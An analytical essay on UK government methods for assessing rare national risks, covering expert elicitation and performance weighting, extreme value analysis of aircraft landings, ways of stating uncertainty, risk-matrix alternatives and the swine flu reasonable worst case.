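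2N × the sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s/p).

For expert A, the sum is 0.0444, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. For expert B, the sum is 0.751 and the result is 15.0. The analyst then uses a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Expert A scores 0.83. Expert B scores 0.0018 by Hanea and Nane's formula, although they report a score of around 0.01.

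With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, because a perfect score of 1 would require half an answer to fall in each outer interval. Reaching 1 takes at least 20 questions.

An expert could avoid surprises by giving very wide ranges. If all ten true values fell inside the ranges, five on each side of the middle estimate, the calibration score would still be a respectable 0.55. The analyst therefore also calculates an information score, which measures how tightly an expert's probabilities are concentrated compared with an even spread over the whole plausible range. For a percentage that could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, an expert who gives quantiles of 5, 15 and 25 scores about 1.2, and one who gives 10, 30 and 50 scores about 0.6.

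An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Calibration matters far more, because information scores in a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands or more. Expert B would need to be about 460 times as informative as expert A to earn the same weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined forecast scores best. In theory, the cut-off also ensures that, over a large number of questions, experts get the best expected score only by stating what they really believe.

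Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a panel on the damage that invasive species had done to fishing and other benefits of the American Great Lakes. Nine specialists answered 13 seed questions. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about two billionths, and only two of the nine received any weight. The combined forecast scored 0.93, compared with 0.04 when all nine were weighted equally. The expert with the worst calibration score also gave the most precise answers, as measured by the information score.

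The scores are less precise than they appear. Hanea and Nane imagine two experts who give the same 5% and 95% quantiles for ten questions, but the second expert's middle estimates are exactly right on four of them. The second expert is the better forecaster but scores 0.39, while the first scores 0.83, because of how the formula assigns values that fall on a boundary. The chi-square distribution is also a poor approximation with only ten questions. Only large differences between experts' scores mean much, and Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for most studies instead of the usual eight to ten.

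### Do performance weights work?

These panels show most clearly that experts are overconfident. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 panels that met between 2006 and March 2015. Only 87 of the 320 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) examined 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts on 49 panels. They found that true values clustered at the extreme ends of the experts' ranges or outside them, and that underconfidence was relatively rare.

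These figures count against choosing experts for their boldness. The experts whom government is likely to recruit already give ranges that are too narrow, and favouring those less afraid of being wrong would probably make the ranges narrower still. The figures do not prove that scientists in general are overconfident, because people who agree to join such a panel may be less cautious than those who decline.

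Reputation is not a good guide either. According to Colson and Cooke, a review of six panels found that experts' ratings of one another matched years of experience and publications, but not performance on the questions. A department that filled its database with the most eminent experts would have people who knew the subject, but would learn little about how well they could judge probabilities.

Experts do seem to differ in skill. Nane and Cooke shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert held a random mixture of the real experts' forecasts. If real experts differed only by luck, the best real expert should have beaten the typical best imaginary expert in about half the panels. This happened in 36 of 49 panels, a result that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries.

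It is harder to show that weighting experts by their scores improves the final forecast. For the typical panel in the same data, Nane and Cooke report these results:

| Median across 49 panels | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Information score | 0.49 | 1.09 |
| Average error of the middle estimate | 84% | 60% |

Critics object that such comparisons make the method look better than it is, because the analyst uses the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. A fair test would use the target questions, but their answers rarely become known. Analysts later obtained those answers for only two of the 45 panels held up to 2006, and for none of the 33 panels after that. Researchers have therefore used some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test the forecast. Colson and Cooke report that performance weights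 beat equal weights on this test in 26 of the 33 panels.

Researchers disagree about how to run this test. Some critics, including Robert Clemen, and Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng, removed one seed question at a time and tested the forecast on it. Cooke replied that this is biased against his method, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight, and the forecast is then tested on that same question. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, also found that many of Lin and Cheng's figures did not match the published ones. He could not tell which study they had used for six of their 28 panels.

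He also found errors in the computer code of a third group, led by Franco Flandoli. For a panel on Vesuvius, the group had found that Cooke's method, performance weights, had a slightly higher combined score than equal weights, at 0.377 against 0.365. With checked code, equal weights scored higher, at 0.380 against 0.231. On the other panel where Cooke could make the comparison, performance weights still scored higher.

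Cooke invented the method and is an author of most of this evidence, so independent tests would be useful. Still, he published the Vesuvius result, and 26 wins out of 33 is too many to put down to luck, though the method does not always win. David Hartley and Simon French propose a different way of combining forecasts, based on Bayes' rule, in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*.

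Asking experts for ranges may matter more to a government department than how it weights their answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used a simple average of experts' middle estimates as their baseline. Combining the experts' full probability distributions with equal weights, then taking the middle of the result, was 46 per cent better. Performance weights raised the improvement to 65 per cent, so about 70 per cent of the gain needed no scoring of experts. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to have a very heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are fairly common. Averages of such forecasts may never stabilise, however many experts take part.

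The analyst also has to combine the experts' ranges, and it is better to average their probabilities than their quantiles because this preserves their disagreement. Suppose one expert gives a median of 15 per cent and a 90 per cent range of 5 to 25, and another gives a median of 50 and a range of 40 to 60. Averaging the quantiles gives a median of 32.5 and a 90 per cent range of 22.5 to 42.5. If each expert's probability is spread evenly between quantiles, neither gives the truth more than about a 13 per cent chance of falling in that range. Colson and Cooke report that averaging quantiles produced calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 of 33 panels. The lowest score from averaging probabilities with equal weights was 0.04.

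Equal weighting therefore seldom goes badly wrong, and its main fault is its wide ranges. These are a considerable drawback in a business forecast, but for a rare disaster a department might reasonably accept them to hear every expert, especially as the full method gave all the weight to one person in 13 of the 33 panels. That person may have the best record on ordinary questions and still lack the one piece of knowledge that matters, as the health scientists did with the ventilation holes. A department that uses performance weights should also look at the forecasts of the experts who received no weight.

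### From seed questions to unprecedented events

The classical model relies on the assumption that experts who do well on seed questions will also do well on the target questions. Hanea and Nane see no reason to think that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the connections between quantities. The panel's eleventh recommendation, on linked and compounding risks, depends on judging connections, so the scores from an ordinary elicitation would be a poor guide to which experts to ask.

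Seed questions are also a poor test of how well experts judge very small probabilities. They test whether about one true value in ten falls outside an expert's 90 per cent range, whereas the NRA dealt with chances of 1 in 1,000 or less. If an expert gives each of 100 unrelated events a chance of 1 in 1,000 when the real chance is 1 in 100, there is still a 37 per cent probability that none of them happens and the expert's record looks perfect. No department could write enough seed questions to detect such errors.

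Weighting the experts better cannot correct a mistake that the whole panel shares. Nane and Cooke examined a 2018 panel of 20 experts on melting ice sheets, noting where the true answer to each of 16 seed questions fell within each expert's distribution. Differences between the questions accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in these positions, and differences between the experts' averages for less than 2 per cent. This means that the experts tended to err in the same direction on a given question. On two questions, nearly all their estimates were too low. The experts were not necessarily equally good, since one who is often far too high and equally often far too low can have the same average as a careful one.

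Elicitation works best for quantities that are measurable in principle, in fields that have related measurements. Colson and Cooke give the example of a new substance's toxicity to humans, for which researchers may already have results from animals. They also pass on a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where outcomes depend heavily on human behaviour. By that standard, the method suits volcanoes better than terrorism, although one of the 33 panels covered terrorism.

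When data are scarce, analysts can break the question of how likely an unprecedented disaster is into parts that experts have some experience of, such as how often a volcano erupts, how much ash or gas it gives off and how long the eruption lasts. This is more practical than asking for the probability in one step. The British government has done something like this. Cooke's list of applications includes a panel that Aspinall ran for the government to describe the source of an Icelandic fissure eruption, in which lava and gas escape through long cracks in the ground. Another of Aspinall's panels, for a health protection body in England, estimated how the effect of biological weapons on people varies with the dose.

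Both panels began with a known hazard. An analyst cannot write seed or target questions about a risk that nobody has thought of. Departments would therefore still have to rely on mixed panels and red teams for the Blackett panel's third group of risks, those that most experts would struggle to identify. Nobody has tested these methods as Cooke and his colleagues have tested elicitation, and the review offers no evidence of how often they find anything.

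## How can the likelihood of a rare event be estimated, and ignorance stated?

Once a risk is identified, the department that owns it has to judge how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The panel wanted departments to use probabilistic analysis where it is available (recommendation 5) and to consider supplementary approaches (recommendation 10). The Government Office for Science divided assessment methods into heuristic, deterministic and probabilistic ones.

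In a heuristic assessment, experts or other interested people give a risk a subjective score, such as red, amber or green. Assessors generally use this method when they have opinions but few measurements. An amber score has no fixed meaning, so two departments could give it to risks whose likelihoods differ a hundredfold, and no later event would show that either was wrong.

In a deterministic assessment, the analyst works out the consequences of one specified scenario, often an extreme one. The review's example is the crash of a single aircraft, where the maximum number of passenger deaths is the capacity of an Airbus A380, the biggest airliner then in service. This figure is easy to defend but holds only for the scenario as worded. It leaves out people on the ground, and a collision between two full airliners could exceed it.

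Natural hazards have no upper limit equivalent to a full aircraft. Gordon Woo, in *Catastrophe risk engineering*, compared historical records of natural hazards to Olympic records, because both are liable to be broken. After the tsunami of March 2011, a reassessment for the Japanese government raised the maximum wave height that engineers should expect on the country's southeastern coast to two to four times the 2003 design values.

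A probabilistic assessment covers many possible events and estimates the chance of each level of loss. Ministers can then decide what level of risk they will tolerate, or choose the option with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. They also need these estimates to judge whether a precaution is worth its cost. Woo's example is fire protection for road tankers carrying liquefied petroleum gas. It could cost around €10 million for each life saved, a figure that depends on an estimate of how often tankers explode.

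### Why worst cases are hard to compare

The Government Office for Science warned that a worst-case flood is difficult to compare with a worst-case tornado, because the two scenarios will probably differ in likelihood as well as in harm. Some invented figures show how misleading the comparison can be:

| Yearly chance of at least this many deaths | Flood | Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10 |
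| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The flood is deadlier than the tornado in every row. But suppose the flood experts take the 1 in 100 case as their worst case, and the tornado experts take the 1 in 10,000 case. The tornado then seems ten times as deadly, only because its experts considered rarer events. The two groups can avoid this by first agreeing on a probability, then estimating how much harm each hazard could do at that probability. Even then, the ranking holds only at the probability they chose, since the hazard that is worse in an ordinary bad year may not be worse at the extreme.

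The NRA partly avoided the problem because officials scored the likelihood of each reasonable worst case as well as its impact, which added a rough probability to a deterministic assessment. But a risk's place on the matrix still depended on which scenario the department picked. In the example above, replacing the 1 in 100 flood with the 1 in 10,000 flood on the same river would lower the risk's likelihood by two bands and raise its death toll twentyfold.

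Scenarios are more useful for finding out whether an organisation could cope. Lloyd's of London uses them to test both its whole market and its syndicates, the separately funded groups that take on risks there. *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* lists 11 compulsory scenarios for 2026, including a Japanese earthquake, a British flood and two Atlantic windstorms in succession. Every syndicate estimates its losses in each, and Lloyd's adds them up. Syndicates must also devise two scenarios covering serious losses that the standard ones miss. A further set covers specialist risks, such as satellites and aviation collisions, and syndicates report those losses only if they exceed a threshold.

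Under its 2026 guidance, Lloyd's generally limits a syndicate's loss in a scenario, before reinsurance, to 80 per cent of its required capital plus forecast profit. After reinsurance, the limit is 30 per cent. A syndicate can check whether it meets these limits without knowing how likely the scenario is. But the same limit allows a syndicate to take more risk on a likely disaster than on a rare one, because it may suffer the permitted loss more often.

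Lloyd's therefore collects forecasts from catastrophe models as well. The Government Office for Science noted that scenarios also serve as a check on such models, to prevent overreliance on complicated mathematics. Scenarios can also cover events with little loss history for a model to use. In January 2026, a panel of the market's trade association, LMA (2026), reviewed work on scenarios for a limited war in the South China Sea and a "doom loop" in credit markets.

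Government could borrow the rule about self-devised scenarios by requiring every department to add two serious events missing from the National Risk Assessment. Officials would then have to look for omissions instead of waiting for somebody to propose a risk.

### How far can past extremes predict worse ones?

When there are plenty of measurements, extreme value analysis can estimate the chance of an event worse than any on record. A footnote in the review gives the example of aircraft that touch down too far along the runway at Heathrow. Unpublished work on a major airline's flight data had found that the distribution of these "deep landings" had a heavy tail. The officials wrote that a jumbo jet might one day run off the end of the runway and end up on the M25 motorway.

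The analyst first chooses a threshold far enough along the runway that only unusual landings pass it. For each of those landings, the analyst measures the excess, which is the distance between the threshold and the point where the aircraft touched down. The next step is to fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses:

P(excess over threshold greater than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

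The scale, σ, is in metres and reflects the typical size of an excess. The shape, ξ, determines how quickly the probability falls as the excess grows. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), which gives a thin tail. When ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|.

Gissibl, Klüppelberg and Mager (2016), in *Big Data*, explain why one formula can serve very different subjects. Under weak mathematical conditions, the amounts by which values exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the data look like. Similarly, averages of many measurements tend towards the bell curve.

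Suppose σ is 100 metres. The chance that a landing already past the threshold goes further by at least a given distance is then:

| Distance past the threshold | Heavy tail (ξ = 0.2) | Thin tail (ξ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 40% | 37% |
| 200 m | 19% | 14% |
| 500 m | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 m | 0.4% | 0.005% |

An airline with 100 such landings would expect 19 of them to go beyond 200 metres under the heavy tail and 14 under the thin one, a difference that chance could easily produce. At 1,000 metres, where the airline has little or no data, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 90. Heathrow had more than 230,000 landings a year. If one landing in 1,000 passed the threshold, an excess of 1,000 metres would occur about once a year under the heavy tail and about once a century under the thin one.

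More data make the estimate much more precise. By a standard approximation, the error in estimating ξ from n excesses is about (1 + ξ)/√n. With 100 excesses and a best estimate of 0.1, the 95 per cent range for ξ runs from about −0.1 to 0.3. If σ stays at 100 metres, an excess of 1,000 metres is impossible at the bottom of that range and has a chance of about 1 per cent at the top. With 10,000 excesses, the highest and lowest plausible chances of such an excess would differ by a factor of a little over two.

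The analyst could get more data by lowering the threshold, but this would include ordinary landings, which may follow a different pattern and distort the curve. Extrapolation also assumes that whatever produces moderately deep landings also produces extreme ones. Pilots who see that they will touch down much too late can abandon the landing, which would make the longest landings rarer than the curve predicts. Brake failures have the opposite effect, because they turn manageable landings into accidents.

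The Government Office for Science considered one such combination, a deep landing followed by brake failure on a very wet day. Suppose the chances are 1 in 1,000 for a deep landing, 1 in 100,000 for brake failure and 1 in 100 for very wet conditions. If the three are unrelated, they coincide at Heathrow about once in 43,000 years. If very wet weather makes deep landings five times as likely and brake failure ten times as likely, they coincide about once in 870 years. An analyst who studied only landing distances could not tell which estimate was right.

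The airline's work was unpublished, so readers could not check the claim about heavy tails. Gissibl and colleagues later published a similar analysis of about 500,000 flights, none of which had overrun the runway. They compared the greatest deceleration each aircraft had needed to stop in time with the greatest physically possible, rather than analysing the landing point. They estimated the chance of an overrun at 3.72 in 10 million on a dry runway and 49.8 in 10 million on a wet one. Many of their estimates of ξ were close to zero, but this does not refute the Heathrow finding, since deceleration and distance may have different tails.

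If the analysts had known only that 500,000 flights had passed without an overrun, they could have said with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of one on any flight was below about 6 in a million. Their estimate for dry runways is a sixteenth of that because they fitted curves to the hardest stops, so it depends heavily on how well those curves fit. Two combinations of aircraft and runway length account for most of the dry-runway estimate. One is a small Boeing 737 on runways of 3,500 to 4,000 metres, which is surprising because such an aircraft should have ample room to stop. This may indicate a poor fit.

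Gissibl and colleagues had data on half a million flights, but they still had to merge some groups of landings because groups of fewer than 300 gave unreliable results. They also used at least 40 extreme values for each curve. Britain had only four influenza pandemics in the century before the review. Extreme value analysis therefore suits tides, rainfall and aircraft landings much better than pandemics or terrorism, and under the wording "where it is available", departments need not use it on many of the hardest cases. For those they must rely on expert elicitation, with the limits already described.

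### Saying how good the evidence is

A range calculated from a model covers only some of what analysts do not know. Spiegelhalter and Riesch (2011), in *Don't know, can't know*, distinguish five levels of uncertainty. Three are within the analysis: which event will happen, what values the model's parameters have, and which model is right. The other two concern known faults and unknown faults outside the analysis. The range calculated for ξ above covers only uncertainty about a parameter.

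David Spiegelhalter's *Handling uncertainty* (2013) used the hunt for Osama bin Laden to illustrate the difficulty of stating ignorance. Michael Morell, deputy director of the CIA, told President Obama that he would not put the probability that bin Laden was in the compound above 60 per cent, even if a human source had directly confirmed it. Obama complained of getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Spiegelhalter thought people were uneasy about such probabilities because they could not tell how far new information might change them. He proposed reporting a probability separately from the quantity and quality of the evidence for it, and raised the idea of a star rating for risk analyses.

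The review presents four ways of showing what is unknown. One is the "Italian flag", a bar with three coloured parts, which panel member Patrick Godfrey had helped to develop. Green shows evidence for a proposition, red shows evidence against it, and white shows what nobody knows. Suppose engineers assess whether a flood barrier will hold in a severe storm, and their flag is 60 per cent green, 30 per cent white and 10 per cent red. The barrier then has a 60 to 90 per cent chance of holding and a 10 to 40 per cent chance of failing.

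The flag distinguishes a known even chance from complete ignorance. A fair coin gives a flag that is half green and half red, while a barrier that engineers have not studied at all gives one that is entirely white. Somebody who had to state a single probability might say 50 per cent for both.

It can also show when ignorance matters to a decision. Suppose evacuating people would do 5 per cent as much harm as a failed barrier. Officials should then evacuate them, because the chance of failure is at least 10 per cent. If evacuation would do 20 per cent as much harm, the right choice depends on the unknowns represented by the white part, and officials should investigate further if there is time.

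But the Government Office for Science gave no rule for deciding how much of the flag should be white, so two engineers with the same evidence could draw different flags. The flag also works poorly for very small probabilities. If the chance of a disaster is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the flag looks solid red, although the top of the range is 100 times the bottom. Officials would need a logarithmic scale to make the range visible.

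### GRADE and the climate panel's scale

Reviewers for the Cochrane Collaboration, an international organisation that surveys medical trials, use a system called GRADE to rate the evidence for each estimate as high, moderate, low or very low in quality. In the review's example, two trials with 397 patients tested an additional treatment after surgery for cervical cancer. The Government Office for Science called the treatment chemotherapy in the text, but the table beneath is about radiotherapy. Out of 1,000 patients, 160 would die within five years if they had surgery alone, compared with an estimated 134 if they also had the additional treatment.

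The 95 per cent range for the second figure was 48 to 378, so the treatment might have prevented most of the deaths or more than doubled them. The reviewers still rated the evidence as moderate. Doctors who saw only the rating, or only the figure of 134, would have thought the benefit far more certain than it was.

GRADE gives reviewers clearer instructions than the flag does, and *Opioids for chronic non-cancer pain*, a plan for a review of painkiller trials, lists them. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high quality rating, which reviewers lower for bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or signs that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished.

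The definitions of evidence quality have also improved. In the version the Government Office for Science reproduced, evidence was high-quality if further research was very unlikely to change reviewers' confidence in the estimate. This works badly for a rare disaster that nobody can study further, because confidence might never change however poor the evidence was. In the later version, reviewers judge how close the true effect is likely to be to the estimate.

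Officials thought GRADE could be adapted to any numerical risk assessment that needed a judgement of its reliability. *Developing WHO guidelines* partly supports this, concluding that reviewers can use the system to rate evidence from mathematical models with relatively few changes. It also says that no single checklist suits all models, and that modellers should not be the only people who judge a model's credibility. For national risks, most of the evidence on unprecedented events would probably rate as low or very low, so the ratings would do little to distinguish one such risk from another.

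The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses one scale for confidence and another for likelihood. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules. Authors first judge whether the evidence for a finding is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. They then use these judgements to assign a level of confidence, from very low to very high. On the likelihood scale, each term has a fixed meaning. For example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, and "exceptionally unlikely" means 1 per cent or less.

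Authors should match what they report to how much they know. If they barely understand a process, they describe only the evidence and the degree of agreement. If they know the direction of a change, or its order of magnitude, they add a level of confidence where they can. They give the probability of an event, or a full distribution, only when their confidence is high or very high. They must not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know. The white flag prevents this mistake.

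The likelihood scale would need changing before the NRA could use it. Its bottom category, 0 to 1 per cent, covers the two lowest bands of the 2012 matrix and part of the third. The climate panel still uses the 2010 rules, according to Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026), in *Background material*. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* finds that authors' statements of confidence under these rules often rest on expert judgement instead of a process that others could repeat.

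### Should officials give a number when the evidence is poor?

An official with weak evidence who follows GRADE gives a provisional number and marks it as unreliable, while one who follows the climate panel's rules, as the Government Office for Science read them, gives no probability distribution unless confidence is high. Officials advised readers not to exaggerate the difference, since both systems let people express caution and humility.

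But the difference mattered for the NRA, because officials kept risks with too little evidence off the matrix. A scientist who withheld a number because they were unsure could therefore have helped keep a serious risk out of the plan.

Numerical estimates are hardest to defend where experts disagree. Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, an article the review cites, described 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave a tiny range of uncertainty or none, yet results across the studies differed by many orders of magnitude and could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. He argued that advisers should set out the competing interpretations and the assumptions behind each, as members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee do when they disagree about interest rates.

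This is a better argument against relying on a single number than against using numbers at all, since the disagreement was visible only because all 63 studies had published figures. Officials who avoid numbers can still sound too certain. Spiegelhalter notes in his slides that the minister John Gummer declared beef safe in 1990. Six years later, the government admitted a link between BSE, the cattle disease, and its fatal human form. Even a rough probability with a poor rating would have given the public a better idea of what scientists did not know.

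Leaving numbers off a chart does not solve the problem either. The Government Office for Science explained that the public register's matrix omitted numbers and scales to avoid a false sense of accuracy. (The register's 2012 edition, published around the same time, did print likelihood bands.) Readers of a matrix without scales still see each risk at one exact point, and cannot tell which positions are based on long records and which on guesswork.

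Helgeson, Bradley and Hill (2018), in *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment*, propose a compromise in which experts state their confidence in a probability range, and can be more confident in a wide range than in a narrow one. Their example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Scientists could have medium confidence that the chance of more than 6°C is at most 10 per cent and high confidence that it is at most 33 per cent. These statements are consistent, and ministers can choose between them according to how cautious they want to be.

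Helgeson and colleagues also show why a rating is useful alongside a number. In 2013 the climate panel gave 1.5 to 4.5°C as the likely range for climate sensitivity, the same range as in 1990, despite a great deal of research in between. Readers could not tell from the range alone that the evidence had become stronger.

Officials could use the same method on the risk matrix. They might have high confidence that the chance of a hazard occurring within five years is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 20, but only low confidence that it is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200. They could show this with a pale bar across three likelihood bands, with the middle band shaded more darkly. The hazard would then stay on the matrix, and ministers could see how uncertain its likelihood was.

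### Renn's classes and Beddington's verdict

Ortwin Renn, whose scheme Beddington had included in his 2010 slides, proposed a larger change. He drew on a report by a German government advisory council that judged risks by nine criteria. Two are the familiar ones, the extent of damage and the probability of occurrence. The others are:

- incertitude, or how unsure the estimates are
- ubiquity, or how widely the damage spreads
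- persistency, or how long it lasts
- reversibility
- delay between the cause and the damage
- violation of equity, where some people bear the risk and others benefit
- potential of mobilisation, or how strongly the public is likely to react.

These criteria bring out differences that a single impact score can hide. Radioactive contamination and a conventional explosion might do similar damage at first, but the contamination lasts longer and is harder to clean up. Renn reduced the nine criteria to six classes of risk, named after figures from Greek mythology, each with a general approach to managing it:

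| Class | Damage | Probability | Examples | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | High | Low | Nuclear energy, large chemical plants | Scientific |
| Cyclops | High | Uncertain | Floods, earthquakes | Scientific |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | Human interference in ecosystems, the greenhouse effect | Precautionary |
| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain | Long-lasting organic pollutants | Precautionary |
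| Cassandra | High, but delayed | High | Climate change caused by humans | Public discussion |
| Medusa | Low | Low | Mobile phones | Public discussion |

The scheme allows for ignorance, since three of its six classes are for risks whose probability is uncertain. If engineers could estimate the damage from a solar storm but not how often such storms occur, the storm would be a Cyclops risk, and the first task would be to find out their frequency. The classes are hard to apply consistently, though. The greenhouse effect is an example of Pythia, where damage and probability are both unknown, while climate change is an example of Cassandra, where both are known. The review gives no cut-offs to help a department choose between classes.

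In 2020 Beddington told the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that the review's alternative to the risk matrix was "very complicated" and that it was hard to see how government could usefully adopt it. He did not name the alternative, but Renn's scheme is the only one the review presents. Beddington was fairly content with the matrix and thought the 2017 register was clear enough for the public.

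His verdict is reasonable if the choice is between the matrix and Renn's six classes, but it is a weaker objection to the flag, GRADE or confidence levels, because officials could add any of these to an existing estimate. Beddington himself wanted more detail than the matrix provided. When Lord Rees objected that risks in the highest impact grade could differ in severity by a factor of at least 100, Beddington suggested keeping a simple matrix but expanding individual points into several scenarios to show the range of outcomes. His successor, Sir Mark Walport, also favoured more scenarios, but warned that too much complication could produce "a complete mess".

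Stirling's experience suggests that ministers can cope with more detail than officials expect. In 1999 he and his colleagues mapped how different science advisers ranked the options for genetically modified crops and how those rankings depended on their assumptions. Several civil servants told him that such results would be "absolutely no use" in making policy, but Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, welcomed having the alternatives laid out. This was only one minister's reaction, and Stirling was describing the reception of his own work. Still, Beddington had praised the matrix for its clarity to the public, and ministers deciding how much to spend on a risk need more information than its position on a chart.

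## What is a reasonable worst case, and what does it leave out?

The reasonable worst case a department chooses affects a risk's place on the matrix, and planners use it to estimate how many people might need treatment, shelter or evacuation.

### How departments build the scenario

The Cabinet Office set out how to write a reasonable worst case in its method for the 2019 combined assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) disclosed. The department responsible for a risk writes a "challenging yet plausible" version of it, drawing on past events, data or intelligence reports. It may set the event in a particular place, such as London, even though something similar could happen elsewhere. For a long-running problem such as modern slavery, which has no single moment of crisis, the department describes an increase over a stated period.

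The department then fills in a spreadsheet on the scenario's likelihood and effects. In 2019 the spreadsheet covered seven kinds of harm, most of them with several measures. The measures for human welfare included deaths, injuries, evacuations and the need for temporary shelter. The Cabinet Office turned the answers into scores from 0 to 5 and combined them into an overall impact score.

Officials ask every department for a reasonable worst case so that they do not compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. Planners also use the scenario to decide how much to prepare for. The Conservative MP Gavin Barwell read out the government's definition in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Westminster Hall debates in the Commons on 15th Sep 2011* (2011). The definition excludes scenarios so unlikely that planning for them would probably use disproportionate resources.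 Planners who prepare for the reasonable worst case should have "a high probability of meeting the demands posed by the hazard".

This definition gives no figure for how improbable a scenario must be before officials exclude it. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who worked on the official estimates for swine flu, told the Commons Science and Technology Committee that the term was subjective. The definition also combines two separate questions, how bad an event could be and how much it is worth spending to prepare.

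Readers can also easily attach the wrong likelihood to a worst case. When Matt Hancock became Health Secretary in July 2018, an official's briefing note put the chance of a pandemic at 3 per cent a year, because there had been three in the 20th century. The same sentence put the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported. Multiplying the two figures gives an average of 22,500 deaths a year. But only one of those three pandemics, in 1918, came near that severity, which suggests a chance of about 1 per cent a year and an average of 7,500 deaths. Each figure in the note was defensible, but together they made the worst case look three times as likely as the record suggested.

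### What the Blackett panel thought

Francis Maude, then Minister for the Cabinet Office, told MPs in the September 2011 debate that the Blackett panel had examined the reasonable worst case. He said the panel agreed with the government that it was essential for planning and building capability, but thought officials should consider how they used it in public, where the most likely case might be more useful. Maude expected the review to be published within a few weeks.

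The review appeared four months later and contained almost none of this. The term appears only in the annex that describes the NRA, and in none of the 11 recommendations. The closest the review comes to Maude's account is a sentence endorsing existing guidance that officials should clearly distinguish worst cases from what they expect. The government had told the Commons committee that it would look at the panel's conclusions on the subject, so the MPs were waiting for an answer that the review does not give. Maude's speech is the main evidence of the panel's view, but he did not explain the panel's reasons.

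There is a good case for using different scenarios for planning and for informing the public. A hospital that prepared only for the median outcome would run short about half the time. But someone deciding whether to travel during an outbreak needs to know what will probably happen as well as the worst that could.

### Swine flu and the 65,000 deaths

The 2009 swine flu pandemic had already made the reasonable worst case controversial. Scientists confirmed the first British cases in late April. On 16 July the chief medical officer briefed journalists, who reported that up to 65,000 people in Britain could die. By then 30 had died. The final toll was about 450, or 0.7 per cent of the published figure.

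A worst case can be sound even if the real toll turns out to be low. If officials choose a figure with a 1 in 100 chance of being too low, the real toll should be below it 99 times out of 100, and often far below. But officials did not publicise any such chance with the 65,000 figure, so the public could not tell whether it was sound or inflated.

The chief medical officer gave the committee better evidence against the figure. His own "back of the envelope" calculation had suggested no more than 1,000 deaths, but he did not feel able to dissent from the figure that scientists had agreed. Both numbers could have been reasonable, his as a best estimate and the scientists' as an upper limit, which was the number journalists reported.

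The published figures were also out of date. Ferguson said it took three to four weeks for a new reasonable worst case to get through the Department of Health and the Cabinet Office. During the 2009 pandemic the estimates were falling, so the public was reading figures that the scientists had already lowered. The same delay would be dangerous in a worsening epidemic. If cases doubled every week, there would be 8 to 16 times as many by the time the new estimate came out.

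Andrew Miller, who chaired the committee, accepted that no minister could have withheld the 65,000 figure. Maude defended its release, arguing that scientists have very few cases to work from early in an epidemic, and that it is better for events to turn out milder than a published worst case than worse. He admitted that the word "reasonable" makes the scenario sound like something the government expects. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, had reported general agreement that the term was unhelpful for this reason.

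The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2010) still ranked a human pandemic as the highest risk on its matrix, and noted that swine flu had been less severe than the worst case. Officials were right to keep the ranking, because one mild pandemic is little evidence of how severe the next will be.

### Did the 2 per cent reflect evidence or hospital capacity?

Miller's committee had a more serious complaint about how officials chose the planning scenario. The officials had assumed, based on the 1918 pandemic, that 2 per cent of the people infected would die. The 65,000 figure must have come from a different calculation, because 2 per cent of half the population would be about 600,000 people.

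Ferguson recalled that Beddington and his predecessor, Sir David King, had challenged the modellers by pointing out that bird flu killed 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it. According to Miller, the committee heard that the health service could not plan for such a rate, so officials used 2 per cent. The MPs were greatly concerned that the reasonable worst case reflected the need to decide how much to spend on planning, and not the best available evidence.

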